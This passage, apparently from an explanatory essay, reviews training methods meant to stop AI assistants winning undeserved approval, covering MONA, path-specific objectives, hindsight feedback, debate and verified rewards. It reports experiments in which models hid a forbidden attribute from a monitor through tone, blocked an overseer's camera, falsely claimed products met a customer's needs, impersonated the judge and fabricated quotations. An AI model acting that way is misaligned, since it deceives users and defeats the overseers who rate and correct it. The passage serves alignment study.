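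In another environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality by slanting the tone of the rewrite. It described one set of finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an otherwise identical English one, then rejected the English applicant. With MONA, the model decided about as accurately as was possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its decisions.

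In the third environment, a simple grid world, the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera watching the hole so that it could score with two boxes, but it didn't learn to do this when the horizon was one step.

These tests were artificial. The programming model, for instance, started with an instruction to write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. In one run of the loan test, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it only through tone, so evading a monitor doesn't fully explain that result.

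MONA does nothing about ordinary sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement is rewarded within a single step, and the system also has an incentive to make the overseer think its action will be useful. The length of a step therefore matters. If one step is a whole conversation, MONA won't prevent a model from flattering the user at the beginning to get a better rating at the end.

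MONA also limits what a system can learn to do. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow, and don't recommend it for current ones.

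### Giving no credit for changes in the person

A short horizon ignores everything that happens later, including the honest benefits of good work. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead count later rewards but leave out any part that the system earns by changing something it shouldn't be trying to change. They call this part of the world the *delicate state*. It is hard to say what it ought to be, and easy to do harm by steering it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the charity director's standards could be another:

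```
                    ┌──> quality of next report ──┐
assistant's action ─┤                             ├──> next mark
                    └──> director's standards ────┘
```

The assistant can raise the next mark along either path, but a *path-specific objective* gives it credit only for the upper one. The designer chooses a default action, works out what the director's standards would have been after that action, and calculates the mark using those standards.

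Suppose the marks are the same as before, the next budget contains a flaw that the assistant will admit, and the default action is to do nothing about the flaw.

| What the assistant does beforehand | Actual next mark | Mark that counts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Fixes the budget | 10 | 10 |
| Persuades her to care less about flaws | 9 | 4 |

If the assistant can't fix the budget, ordinary training rewards it for lowering the rater's standards, but the path-specific objective does not.

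The last column is the difficult one, because the director's standards did change and nobody can observe the mark she would have given if they hadn't. When only one step matters, the developer could randomly assign some directors to the default action and see what standards they end up with. This doesn't work over several steps. Suppose a clear report today leads the director to request a more detailed one tomorrow. The detailed report raises tomorrow's mark directly, which should count, but it also teaches her to expect more detail, and that effect should be excluded. The calculation requires her to have read the detailed report for one purpose and not to have read it for the other, which no experiment can arrange. The developer has to rely on a causal model of how she changes, and any errors in that model affect what the system learns.

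The designer also has to choose the default, as with the baseline for bounded influence. The default could include or leave out a budgeting course the director was about to take.

Removing an AI system's incentive to change people doesn't prevent it from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while being pulled in many directions. The trial in which X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right makes that stability doubtful for social media feeds, because the algorithm may have had no incentive to move them.

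The method is also poorly suited to agreement and selective evidence, which work through what the rater believes. A designer could declare the rater's beliefs delicate too, but then the assistant couldn't raise its mark by changing them, so telling the rater the truth about the grant would earn no more than hiding it.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another way to deal with false beliefs is to ask for the rating later, when the rater has seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice on the spot is really rating a prediction:

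rating on the spot = expected benefit, given what the user now believes

An assistant can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic about the outcome. Waiting for the real outcome before rating would help, but it is slow and lets people suffer the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. After the conversation, a user makes a decision, a second model predicts what follows, and the rater judges the conversation with that prediction in view. Even if the prediction is inaccurate, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the second model makes its prediction without access to the assistant's claims.

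They tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see a table of three products, while the customer could see only what the chatbot revealed. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable one, their score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. A larger language model played the customers, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings.

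When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again.

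| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a thumbs-up button would hardly have distinguished between them. Their true scores differed greatly, and the difference comes from real people's decisions, although the purchases were imaginary. But a model provided the ratings used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a chatbot would behave if it learned from real customers' immediate ratings.

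Hindsight also helps only if the consequences reveal the problem. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept their approval, much as the booking assistant kept users' approval when it talked them out of their trips.

The MONA paper objects that feedback based on outcomes brings back the incentive to plan for them. In one version of the experiment with the loan applications, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result replaced the overseer's rating of each rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this steered the copy towards the profitable decision. Real delays also give the assistant time to change how the director feels about the losses. Simulated hindsight mostly avoids this because the later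 rating comes minutes after the conversation, but it can't show the rater much about consequences that take years to develop.

Later feedback reveals when a system won approval by agreeing with raters or leaving things out, but it also lets the system win approval by changing what people want. Shorter horizons have the opposite effects.

### Giving the rater an opposing argument

A rater who can't wait to see the consequences of an answer could instead hear from someone with a reason to point out what the assistant left out. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may be able to question it, much as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human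 judges, many errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have an incentive to present that evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both arrangements with questions about science-fiction stories. The models could read the story and the judges couldn't, although a tool confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the correct one of two answers this often:

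| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, using best-of-*N* to select the arguments that a model of the judge scored highest. More persuasive single advisers made the language-model judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. On these questions, true answers were easier to argue for than false ones, and extra skill increased that advantage.

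The experiment favoured debate in two ways. Much of the benefit of debate came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't see, and in other studies that benefit shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Consultancy also looked worse than it would with an adviser that usually tries to be right, because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose the judges so that about half started out with the wrong general idea. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments and had no secret text to draw on. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

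This result is encouraging for anyone worried about raters rewarding agreement, since many of these judges began with a mistaken belief and changed their minds. But 57.6% is not much better than chance when choosing between two statements, and the human experiments averaged only about a hundred participants each. Carro and colleagues also describe the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

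Reading debates had mixed effects on AI judges, which matters wherever an AI model replaces the human rater. When the judges were not assigned a starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. Its experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles, and removed the forced dishonesty by letting one model propose its own answer and a critic agree or disagree. Compared with a single adviser, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, without rejecting many more of the right ones. Approving wrong answers is the error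 that matters most here, because it rewards the model for a mistake.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking who was right. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain when debate helps. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing, so the charity could get most of the value from a single critical reading of the budget.

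### Training with a critic

Those experiments tested how well judges decide. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from those decisions (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a version of Google's Gemini on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one arrangement, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique, and the solver and the critic competed for its verdict. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

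Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, this didn't happen, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%.

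Keeping the accuracy matters more than gaining the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but earned reward only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They also expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be harder to catch in subjective matters than in mathematics.

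No one has tested whether debate would discourage preference shift. It might, because the solver and the critic divide a fixed amount of reward. If the solver made the judge easier to please, the critic would lose reward and have a reason to object. But both could still learn to appeal to the same prejudices in the judge, and an assistant that talks with someone every day usually has no opponent.

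### Rewards checked against facts

When a program checks the answer, as it can in mathematics, the AI system gets no reward for agreeing with the user's mistake. In the charity's case, a program could check that the columns add up and, if it had the funder's letter, that the grant appears in only one year. In the booking example, the developer could reward only reservations that exist in the airline's records.

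The check on a model's work has to be independent of the model. In the MONA experiments, the model passed tests that it had made easy. Even a sound check may cover only part of the work. A maths solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and rewarding the final answer doesn't stop the model from flattering the reader in its explanation.

Most tasks in which people ask for advice have no such check. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve competing values. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of experiments. The charity's decision about a second warehouse is another example, since it depends partly on how much risk the charity is willing to bear. The same is true of quarrels, therapy and feedback on a poem, where an AI can easily win approval by agreeing with the user and no program can check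 whether the user deserved that agreement.

The table summarises how each change in training affects the three main ways of winning undeserved approval.

| Change to training | Agreement | Selective evidence | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | Still pays at once | Still pays at once | Removes the gain from later ratings, but people may still change as a by-product |
| MONA | Still pays if it pleases the overseer | Still pays within a step, but no longer as preparation for a later one | Removes the gain from later ratings unless the overseer approves of the change |
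| Path-specific objective | Poor fit, because it would also stop rewarding honest correction | Poor fit for the same reason | Removes the gain if the designer can estimate what the person would otherwise have wanted |
| Feedback after consequences | Pays less if the consequences expose the mistake | Pays less if the consequences expose the omission | May pay more if the system can influence the person before the later rating |
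| Debate or a critic | Pays less if the critic knows better and the judge checks | Pays less because an opponent gains by supplying what is missing | Untested |
| Rewards checked against facts | No gain where a program can check the answer | No gain in the answer, but the explanation can still be selective | No gain where ratings play no part in the reward |
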